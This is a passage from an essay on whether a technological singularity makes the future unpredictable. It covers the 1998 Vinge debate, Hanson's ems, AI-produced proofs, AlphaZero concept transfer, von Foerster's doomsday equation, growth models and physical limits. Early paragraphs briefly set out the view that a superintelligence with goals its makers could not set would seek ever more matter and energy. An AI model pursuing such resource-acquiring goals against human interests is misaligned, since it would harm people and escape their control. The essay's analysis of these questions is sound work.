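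The more capable a mind is, the more the future depends on its goals, so a forecaster who doesn't know its goals can't predict anything it can affect. Deep Blue's programmers gave it the goal of winning at chess. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can reliably choose a modern AI's goals, forecasters of superintelligence are in a much worse position than a chess spectator, who can assume that both players are trying to win.

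Yudkowsky argues that people can predict some of the means a greater intelligence would use without knowing its goals. He imagines finding a giant alien machine with pipes of hard metal and superconducting cables. People could tell that it was an efficient device for moving energy, even if they did not know what the energy was for. Many final goals require the same means, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this idea when they predict that a superintelligence would want more matter and energy.

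Instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting behavior when a mind's goals can always absorb more resources. A mind that only wants to answer one question and then stop has little use for a power station. Instrumental convergence also does not show whether people would survive, which is what they most want to know. A mind devoted to human welfare and a mind indifferent to it might both cover a desert with solar panels.

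### The debate of 1998

Critics had already attacked the strong claim from several directions in 1998, when Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it critically. Thirteen people commented, though I. J. Good, who was invited, did not. Vinge replied, and an open debate followed on the Extropians' mailing list from 6 to 20 September. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) presented eight of the contributions in a book chapter, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

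These critics mostly accepted that a machine as intelligent as a person could be built, which Vinge was used to hearing people deny. They objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), pointed out that Vinge had combined three separate claims: that progress becomes extremely fast, that superintelligence arrives, and that the result is unpredictable. He thought making unpredictability part of the definition created "a mental block". If people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they couldn't tell which present actions would help it go well, so they would have no reason to try.

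Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and to keep its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. The future would then follow one of a fairly small number of "tracks", each leading to a world with as much as possible of something that influential people valued when the machine was built. People might know which track they were on and still be unable to work out what that world would look like, or imagine living in it.

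His example of an implausible future was a universe converted into park benches, since he could hardly imagine why anyone would build a mind that wanted that. Yudkowsky and Soares now expect something about as arbitrary, because they think a machine's makers can't choose its values. How much people can predict therefore depends partly on whether makers can set a machine's goals. If they can, a forecaster can learn a great deal by studying the makers.

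Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, objected that predictability comes in degrees. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. A useful forecast only has to identify some futures as more probable than others.

Nielsen also doubted that superhuman minds would control everything. He argued that humans and bacteria could both be called the dominant form of life on Earth, and that machines might likewise fill a niche that people hardly use. Vinge liked the comparison and suggested the surface of a neutron star as one such niche, though he worried about the "second and third rate superhumans" who might stay on Earth. People have lived alongside bacteria but have driven many larger animals to extinction, which makes the comparison less comforting.

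Max More thought that economic life would slow superhuman minds down. They would need money, materials and the cooperation of people and companies, so they would have to work mostly at the slower pace of those partners. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". On that view, forecasters would have time to correct their models as the world changed. The argument is most convincing for a few superhuman minds among billions of people. It is weaker for millions of machines that trade mainly with each other, because they would have less reason to wait for people.

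Hanson rejected Vinge's comparison of humans to goldfish, which assumes that creatures stand on a single scale of intelligence and that each is baffled by those far above it. He thought what mattered was whether a creature can think abstractly at all. Goldfish can't understand explanations because they lack this ability, but people have it and already know a good deal about minds in general. He expected "a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than a sharp horizon.

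Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition. He also came to find a more moderate view plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a human one but has extraordinarily good intuition because vast unconscious processes feed it. People could then understand such a mind's decisions without being able to follow how it reached them.

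The programmer Hal Finney argued that even insects predict humans in the ways that matter to insects. A butterfly instinctively treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often the right response. People might understand superhuman minds no better than a butterfly understands people, and still correctly predict some of what those minds do.

During the debate Vinge also considered whether "horizon" would be a better word than "singularity". He agreed that "horizon" would suit people who became superhuman themselves. But he preferred "singularity", because "horizon" reminded him of earlier technological changes, which the human mind had been flexible enough to absorb. He expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

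Once Hanson had accepted that Vinge didn't mean "unknowable" literally, he disputed the timing instead. He wrote that most people would agree the world might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of progress, but that Vinge expected that much change within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

### Hanson's age of copied minds

Hanson later tried to describe a world beyond the supposed boundary. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumes that engineers learn to scan human brains in enough detail to run them as software. He calls these copied minds "ems" and uses ordinary economics, physics and social science to work out how they would live.

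Hanson's forecast about wages shows his method. If a company can copy a skilled worker as easily as a file, the supply of such workers is almost unlimited. Companies have a reason to keep making copies as long as each one earns more than it costs to run, so competition pushes wages down until they barely cover hardware and energy. Hanson can reach this conclusion without knowing what any em is thinking. He also expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain.

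The book shows that a detailed forecast is possible for a world in which humans no longer do most of the thinking. It is a poor test of Vinge's claim, though, because ems are human minds running faster. Vinge called such minds weakly superhuman and never said they would be unintelligible. Hanson expected the age of ems to last perhaps a year or two by the calendar and said little about what would follow it. His assumption that ems would arrive before other advanced AI also now looks doubtful, since AI systems trained on text already exist and nobody is close to copying a human brain.

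### What no mind can escape

Hanson's wage forecast relies on competition, which can make behaviour predictable even when the competitors are strange. Wherever many independent minds compete for resources, those that are bad at getting and keeping them become rare. Selection has had similarly predictable results in biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs separately evolved much the same streamlined shape, because water resists all swimmers in the same way. An observer who understood water could have predicted that shape, but not other traits such as whale songs.

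These forecasts fail if there is only one powerful mind, or if the powerful minds agree not to compete. Bostrom thought in 1998 that there might well be few independent competitors.

Physical law supports firmer predictions. One of Nielsen's examples was the rule that no signal travels faster than light. If that rule holds, a superintelligence switched on in 2030 can't affect anything a hundred light-years away before 2130, whatever its goals. Nielsen also described how physicists proved in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts known since the 1920s, so people may be able to discover further limits on superhuman minds from existing theories.

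Mathematics also limits what any intelligence can do. Nielsen hoped that computer scientists would learn which problems are beyond any machine, and AI systems are now helping to find out. In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof about multiplying large square matrices (tables of numbers). The method taught in school takes about n³ steps for matrices with n rows and n columns. The scientist Scott Aaronson reported that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4 (Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 in the long run, and no mind can find a method with a lower exponent. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the exponent was 2, so people can be wrong about where such limits lie.

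Chaos limits how far ahead any mind can predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of weather simulations, which after about ten days do worse than guesses from historical averages. AI Impacts also calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom grows by a factor of 244 million, to the size of the disks the ball is hitting. Even measuring the ball's initial position to a thousandth of an atom's width would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

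A mind that can't predict a system may still be able to control it. A pinball player can't foresee where the ball will be after twelve bounces, but can watch it and use the flippers. A superhuman mind could likewise adjust its actions as events unfolded, so chaos limits its ability to predict events more than its ability to control them.

### Understanding a discovery afterwards

People can infer from physical limits what superhuman minds won't do, but much of the future depends on what those minds will discover. Nobody can predict a discovery in full because, as the philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), anyone who could state tomorrow's theory today would already have it. This is true even when the discoverer is no more intelligent than the forecaster. No physicist of 1890 could have described general relativity without inventing it, yet thousands of students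 now learn it every year.

The Event Horizon school's premise about prediction therefore doesn't distinguish superhuman minds from human ones. To distinguish them, Vinge also needs his claim that people could not understand superhuman minds' discoveries even after they were made.

The physicist David Deutsch denies this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He starts from the fact that any universal computer can carry out every computation that another can, given enough time and memory. A person with enough paper can do the same. Deutsch adds that people create explanations, and that there is no higher kind of understanding than this. Other minds might be faster or remember more, but people can make up for this with machines. On this view, humans can in principle understand anything that any mind can.

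Vinge's example of a dog that thinks fast for a thousand years without gaining any human insight seems to count against Deutsch's view. Deutsch can reply that dogs don't create explanations, so speeding one up wouldn't help. Both accept that there is a threshold between dogs and people, but the example doesn't show whether there is another above people, which is where they disagree.

Deutsch's argument is strong for computation but weaker for understanding. Yudkowsky raised the relevant objection in his dispute with Damien Sullivan, when he distinguished carrying out each step of a process from understanding the whole. Deutsch also argues that believing in a permanent limit on human understanding amounts to believing in the supernatural. But the world could have a natural explanation that is too complicated for a human brain, just as a thunderstorm has one that is too complicated for a dog's.

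Time is another obstacle. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. No individual could read a longer explanation, even if every sentence were clear. Groups can do better, and Hanson noted in 1998 that people already manage systems that no individual fully understands. People can now test whether they can follow superhuman work in practice.

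### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside it for ideas that people lacked, then tried to teach them to people.

They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a direction that separated them. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of the network play similar positions, and if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. These two filters removed about 98 percent of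 the candidates.

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without being told what those concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
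| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provoked a small pawn weakness so it could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and slowly build an advantage. The grandmaster chose a natural developing move instead. Players described some of the ideas as "something new" and "not natural".

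The study was small and had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. If the lessons had done nothing, all four players would still have improved by chance about one time in sixteen. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned just to look for odd moves, though players at that level do so anyway. Because the researchers selected concepts that a weaker network could learn, the results can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable.

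Even so, this is better evidence than the goldfish. The best human players appear to have learned some superhuman knowledge from a handful of examples, though they still missed more than half of the puzzles.

Another study suggests that the rest could be harder. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which matter more for its strength, accuracy fell to 50 to 65 percent. This shows that strong play can rest on ideas that don't match existing human ones. People may still be able to learn them, since Schut and colleagues took their concepts from late layers of AlphaZero.

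### A proof that experts could follow

Mathematics is a harder test because a proof can depend on ideas from many fields. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in 2009 while studying whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster on random data.

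A quantum computer that consults its input T times answers "yes" with a probability that is a polynomial in the input's bits, of degree at most 2T. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial varies noticeably, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it, however many bits there are. If this is true, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the next, and stop when the remaining bits hardly matter. It would predict the quantum computer's answer on most inputs, and the number of bits it reads would grow only as a fixed power of T. Quantum computers would then have no exponential advantage in how often they must consult the input to answer yes-or-no questions about random data.

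According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and a program called Lean checked every step. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then read the full proof and called the way it fits together "rather magical". By 8 November they had written an explanation of it for other experts.

In this case, predicting the result, predicting the proof and understanding the proof were three separate things, which the Event Horizon argument does not distinguish. Aaronson had correctly predicted the result seventeen years earlier. Nobody had been able to predict the proof, though some specialists had built their research around looking for one. Once the proof existed, people understood it, partly because it extended earlier human work. Aaronson himself had not yet understood it, and joked that he was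 no longer an expert on his own conjecture (Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). He thought people would very likely have found a proof with some more years of work, so the system may not have been far beyond them.

Other proofs have been harder to understand. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, and a day later hardly any human had understood any of the proofs, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*. One proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, called the new proof's central construction "some alien craziness", as quoted by Aaronson in *Shtetl-Optimized*.

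Her first impressions, on the evening of the release, don't show that the proof is beyond human understanding. She blamed much of the difficulty on terrible writing, and an AI system she asked to state the key claims clearly gathered them from all over the paper. She also thought there was a lot to learn "from the aliens". Lean had checked this proof too, so mathematicians could know the theorem was true before any of them understood why.

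The world may run out of people to study new results before the results become too hard for people to understand. A team of four specialists that needed a month to understand each result would take 31 years to work through the October release. There are enough mathematicians to share that work, but they could not keep up if AI systems produced as many results every day.

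## Can the expansion go on without limit?

AI systems that produced hundreds of new results every day might not keep it up for long, but the open frontier requires that they or their successors do. The case for an open frontier has four premises.

1. Intelligence produces better technology.
2. Better technology raises intelligence.
3. This loop will not weaken soon.
4. Physical limits on computing and expansion are very far away.

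Intelligence produces technology, but slowly if it has nothing else to work with. People had brains like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone planted a crop. The later changes were mostly in how many people there were and how much they could learn from each other. Until recently, technology raised intelligence only in a loose sense, because writing and computers help people think without changing their brains. AI makes the effect much more direct, since a better chip or algorithm improves the machine that does the thinking.

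Most of the doubt is therefore about how strong the loop is and where the limits lie. A much older forecast of unlimited growth had a deadline of November 2026, which has passed.

### Doomsday on a Friday

In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They wrote that world population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

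Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population down, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might be different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate on a larger scale, so it may be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k),

where a₀ and k are constants. If k is close to 1, this is almost dN/dt = a₀N², which reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population, starting from the time of Christ, and got

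N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the date in years. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains before doomsday. The formula missed the estimates by about 7 percent on average, and later modellers still call it extremely accurate for that period, as in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*.

The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, which was too wide for the exact day to be taken seriously.

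| Date | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| November 2022 | 45 billion | 8.0 billion |
| July 2026 | 479 billion | 8.3 billion |
| 12 November 2026 | 62 trillion | 8.3 billion |

The 2026 figure is the United Nations projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion, but the difference hardly matters here. By the formula, everyone alive on the last day would have had about two square metres of land.

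The forecast did well for decades. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. It fell behind the forecast later in the 1990s.

The growth rate showed the departure from the formula earlier than the population total did. In 1963 the formula required growth of about 1.6 percent a year. The actual rate was higher and peaked at 2.1 percent between 1962 and 1965, according to The News International's *Growing world population to be 8 billion by 15th*. From 1980 onwards the formula required more than 2.1 percent, so by then the world must have been growing too slowly to stay on the curve. Because the population had grown faster than required in the 1960s, the total took more than a decade to fall below the curve.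 In 2026 the population grew by 0.83 percent.

The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* gives a common explanation, that the model had no limit on resources. Its sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, shows that the formula fits the data reasonably well once it includes a ceiling. But the ceiling only describes the slowdown and does not explain it. Food did not run out, and DeGeurin (2026) points out in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that von Foerster had correctly assumed human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed.

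The link between technology and births failed. For most of history, people who could produce more food had more surviving children. In the twentieth century, people increasingly became richer and had smaller families instead. Women had 3.3 children on average in 1990 and have 2.3 now, according to IISD's *global population to peak this century*, and the UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Demographers didn't foresee this much sooner than anyone else. According to UN DESA's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), the UN had put the chance of a peak before 2100 at only around 30 percent a decade earlier.

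Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that to hold the population steady, people would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. They imagined a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat". The global birth rate has since fallen by roughly half without any worldwide mechanism to force it down, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected some limit to take effect in time. The joke about great-great-grandchildren being "squeezed to death" supports this reading.

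The infinity meant that some assumption had to fail before 2026, but it did not show which one or when. The assumption about family size began to fail half a century early. The formula also breaks down when run backward, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. In a curve of technological growth, the first assumption to fail might concern the electricity supply, the time it takes to build factories, or investors' willingness to keep paying.

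### Economies that speed up

Population growth stopped accelerating, but this doesn't show that technology must do the same, because the world economy kept growing after families became smaller. Economists have therefore looked for acceleration in economic output.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, compared growth curves with estimates of world output going back two million years. Curves that reach infinity fitted the estimates badly. The best of them had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. A sequence of three exponential "modes" had an average error of 1.7 percent.

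| Mode | Output doubles every |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

Farming grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. Before hunting, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, and Hanson found that hunting grew about 150 times faster than that. If another growth mode arrives with a similar jump in speed, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. According to a later abstract of the paper, the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century, and *Testing My Growth Model* adds that the transition would take less than five years.

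The evidence supports the forecast only weakly. The forecast extends a pattern of three jumps, one of which concerns brains instead of output, and the earliest data are little better than guesses. Hanson also expected the economy in its industrial mode to gradually approach a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12 percent a year, but it has been growing at roughly 3 percent. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise found that growth over the past half-century lagged far behind the long-run trend.

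The pattern also can't continue for long. Each earlier human mode lasted about eight or nine doublings of output. At two weeks per doubling, the next mode would end in about four months, and the economy after it would double every two or three hours. Hanson thought it reasonable to wonder about one more mode, but not to expect an endless series of faster ones.

David Roodman tried to fix the weakness in such curve-fitting in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). If a model treats every departure from its curve as an error, almost any curve can be said to fit history. Roodman instead built chance into growth itself, so that a plague or an invention affects all later growth. When he fitted this model to world output over the past 12,000 years, it implied that output would almost certainly become infinite, with a median date of 2047.

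Roodman took the result to mean that the history of growth is unstable, and that an economy with such a history could take off or collapse more easily than one that had always grown steadily. He did not expect infinite output. Growth was faster than his model predicted during the industrial revolution and has been slower than it predicted in recent decades. As with von Foerster's model, the date it gives is meaningless if growth no longer follows the old law.

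### Looking for signs of an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus asked what the statistics should look like if an economic singularity were coming. *Failed Singularity Model* describes an example in which machines become 10 percent more productive every year and the number of workers stays the same. The outcome depends on how easily machines can replace labour.

If machines can't replace workers well, workers remain a bottleneck, and their share of income grows as machines get cheaper. If machines can replace workers easily enough, businesses spend a growing share of their money on machines, and eventually almost all income goes to the owners of machines. Growth then accelerates, even though the rate of invention stays the same.

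Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, derived several tests from this idea and applied them to the United States. Most of them failed, as Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* reported. Productivity was not accelerating, the price of capital goods was not falling ever faster relative to wages, and capital was not growing rapidly compared with output. The share of income going to capital was rising, though slowly, and computers and software made up a growing part of the capital stock. Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near", and his results implied it would come no earlier than about 2100.

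These are good tests for a slow economic change, and anyone can run them again. But the data mostly came from the years before AI could do much research or office work. The tests also measure the whole economy, which is mostly things like housing, food and health care. AI could transform research at a few companies years before any of these numbers moved. So the failed tests are strong evidence that no singularity was under way in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence against one in the 2030s.

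### When growth becomes infinite

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), a theoretical paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In one, the growth rate rises forever but output is finite at every date. In the other, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

A simplified version of their reasoning shows what separates the two. Let A be the state of technology and K the number of machines doing research, and suppose that machines do all of it. Then

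dA/dt = K × A^φ.

The number φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they help, and negative if the easy discoveries are already gone. Now suppose that better technology lets people build more machines, so that K grows as A^m. Substituting gives

dA/dt = A^(m + φ).

If m + φ is greater than 1, technology becomes infinite at a finite date. If the sum equals 1, technology grows exponentially, and if the sum is less than 1, growth slows down. Discoveries can therefore become harder to make without ending the explosion, as long as the number of machines rises fast enough to compensate. If φ is −1, for example, m must be greater than 2.

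All this assumes complete automation. Aghion, Jones and Jones stressed that growth may depend less on what machines do well than on the essential tasks that are hard to improve. Suppose that a research project has ten steps of equal length and that machines learn to do nine of them instantly. The project becomes ten times faster, and improving those nine steps further makes no difference. If the tenth step is a clinical trial or the construction of a factory, a cleverer machine may shorten it but can't skip it.

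This objection is stronger against infinite growth than against very fast growth. A world that did research ten times faster would still make a century's worth of discoveries in ten years.

### S-curves

Some critics think that technology has been on an S-curve all along. The standard equation for one is

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/L),

where L is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below it. When x is at 1 percent of the ceiling, it grows 99 percent as fast as a true exponential, so the two are almost impossible to tell apart. Growth in absolute terms is fastest at half the ceiling, and then it slows.

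The Extropians' old definition, which Yudkowsky rejected, put the singularity at this midpoint. That definition makes a singularity almost certain, because any process with a ceiling has a moment of fastest growth. It also makes the singularity rather undramatic, because half of the progress is still to come, the curve passes through the point smoothly, and people could identify it reliably only years later.

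The physicist Theodore Modis has argued for the S-curve in more detail. He collected milestones from the history of life and technology, which Kurzweil later used for the chart that Kevin Kelly criticised. Modis thought they fitted an S-curve whose fastest change came around 1990. In 2021 he reported that an exponential trend would have produced about five milestones as important as the internet or nuclear energy over the previous twenty years, and that he could find none.

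Modis was right that the data don't favour an exponential over an S-curve. But his test depends on the same sort of judgment as Kurzweil's chart. Five years later, most people would probably put AI on the list.

The bigger difficulty is that an S-curve is of little use for prediction unless someone knows where the ceiling is. Early data don't show where it is, because the early part of the curve looks the same whatever the value of L. If x doubles every sixteen months, a ceiling ten times higher delays the midpoint by less than four and a half years, and a ceiling a million times higher delays it by about 27. Everyone agrees that growth in computing will level off, but the important question is whether it will do so before or after machines have far surpassed people, and the shape of the curve can't settle that.

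### Ideas that become harder to find

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives a reason to expect an early slowdown. Researchers pick the easiest problems first, so later ones take more work. He relies partly on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this effect. They found that keeping chips improving at the pace of Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

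Thorstad is right that this undermines any simple belief that progress speeds itself up. With constant effort, chips would have improved more and more slowly. But the figures support him less on how fast the difficulty rose. Research effort grew 18-fold over roughly 21 doublings, so each doubling must have needed about 15 percent more research than the one before. In Yudkowsky's doubling series, where the researchers run on the chips they design, the loop keeps accelerating as long as each doubling takes less than 100 percent more work than the last, and 15 percent is far below that.

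*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar result from historical data, in which each doubling of research on computer hardware has led to roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. So the feedback loop can remain strong enough to accelerate even as ideas become much harder to find.

Thorstad also objects that chip research needs laboratories, test equipment and factories, which don't speed up when the researchers do. This seems a better objection than the one that ideas get harder to find.

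### How strong the loop is now

Software avoids some of these delays, since nobody has to build a factory to try a new training method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that pace, the computing needed for a given level of ability halves about every four and a half months.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent gains in model capabilities had come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which was less than outsiders had generally estimated. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for their experiments.

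These figures show that software is improving fast, but not that the improvement would sustain itself, because AI companies have also been hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Whether AI systems could keep up the pace alone depends on how much progress a given amount of research produces.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets companies run twice as many of them. If doubling the research more than doubles the software's efficiency, each doubling comes sooner than the last, but if efficiency less than doubles, progress slows down. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It also estimates that software could improve about a trillionfold, or forty doublings, before it reaches physical limits.

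The table combines these estimates with a starting pace of six times a year.

| Doublings of software per doubling of research | Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for software to improve a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times as much | Never, in practice |
| 1.0 | Twice as much | 15 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times as much | 3.5 years |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times as much | 1 year |

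The shortest times in the table are unrealistic, because at the central estimate the last doublings would take a day or two each, while training a leading model takes about three months. Shortages of computing for experiments would slow progress further. Still, the table shows how much the outcome depends on a number that researchers know only very roughly. A small change in that number around 1 makes the difference between steady progress and an explosion, and the estimated range includes both. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* accordingly puts the chance that software alone could keep accelerating at about 50 percent.

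The chance of acceleration rises to about 75 percent if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90 percent if robots build the chip factories as well. The last figure is so high because a workforce of robots that can build more robots should at least double its output whenever it doubles in size. These estimates leave out regulation and war, which could stop any of the three loops. The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to act, so an explosion that needed factories might begin no faster than the AI progress of the early 2020s.

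No one knows how fast the expansion might eventually become. One suggested upper bound is a doubling of effective computing every day, about a hundred times the recent pace. Fruit flies, each with a small brain, can double their numbers in days. This shows that a physical computer can reproduce that quickly, though a fly's brain can't run other software.

People who follow the field closely still disagree about what will happen. On 13 November 2026, the date of von Foerster's doomsday, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he no longer thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

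Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

The two forecasts are closer than they look, since full automation is a harder target than matching experts. But Patel's main evidence, progress in mathematics, may not carry over to AI research as well as he hopes. A computer can check a proof in minutes and give the system feedback, while testing whether a new training method works for large models requires training a large model. AI systems depend less on anything outside themselves in mathematics than in any other field, so progress there probably shows the loop at its strongest. That progress does refute the older objection that AI can only repeat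 what people already know.

### The limits set by physics

Even if the loop holds, physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy can do. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. Chips could become roughly a million times more efficient before they reach it. At that limit, the Sun's entire energy output would be enough for about 10^47 erasures a second. Colder machines could do more, and so could "reversible" computers, which avoid erasing information, though nobody has built a practical one.

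In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that the whole universe could perform about 10^90 calculations per second, which is 10^64 times his figure for all human brains. He mentioned speculative theories that would allow 10^120. He also wondered whether a future civilisation might remove the limit altogether by creating or colonising other universes, though there is no evidence that anyone could do so.

Exponential growth would quickly use up even a factor of 10^64. That is about 213 doublings, which at sixteen months each would take 284 years, little more than the time since the start of the industrial revolution.

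In practice, the speed of light would slow growth much earlier. Once a civilisation uses all the matter it has as efficiently as physics allows, it can grow only by reaching more. At best, it can spread outward in a sphere at nearly the speed of light, so its territory would grow with the cube of the time elapsed. After a thousand years of expansion, the next doubling of its territory would take about 260 years. After a million years, it would take about 260,000. Accelerating change would end because each doubling would take longer than the one before. Kurzweil's sixth epoch, in which intelligence fills the universe, would be the slowest part of his story unless there is a way around the speed of light.

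The expansion also has an outer limit, because the space between distant galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate. If this continues, a spacecraft that left today at almost the speed of light could never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 or 17 billion light-years away, because the remaining distance would grow too fast. Astronomers can see the old light of galaxies that are now up to about 46 billion light-years away, so only about a twentieth of the volume they can see is within reach.

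This boundary is the cosmological event horizon, the kind Rindler named in 1956, and it limits travellers just as it hides events from observers. More galaxies cross it every year. Even the parts of a civilisation that had already settled many galaxies would eventually lose contact with each other, as the space between them grew too fast for any message to cross.

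## Claims that the event horizon has already been crossed

Vinge and Kurzweil used the black hole as a metaphor for the limit on how far ahead people can see. A traveller who crosses a black hole's event horizon also can't come back, and feels nothing when crossing. Since 2025, some people who run AI companies have used the metaphor to make these other two points, claiming that the world has passed a point of no return and that hardly anyone noticed.

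The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes an interview in which Nick Bostrom made the same comparison. He said that to someone gliding over the horizon, "everything still seems the same as before".

The idea of an irreversible crossing is older. Glenn Zorpette, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), wrote of a "technoindustrial rampage that will suck us beyond the event horizon". Such a rampage would be easy to notice. In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, called the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" (LaPresse, 2026).

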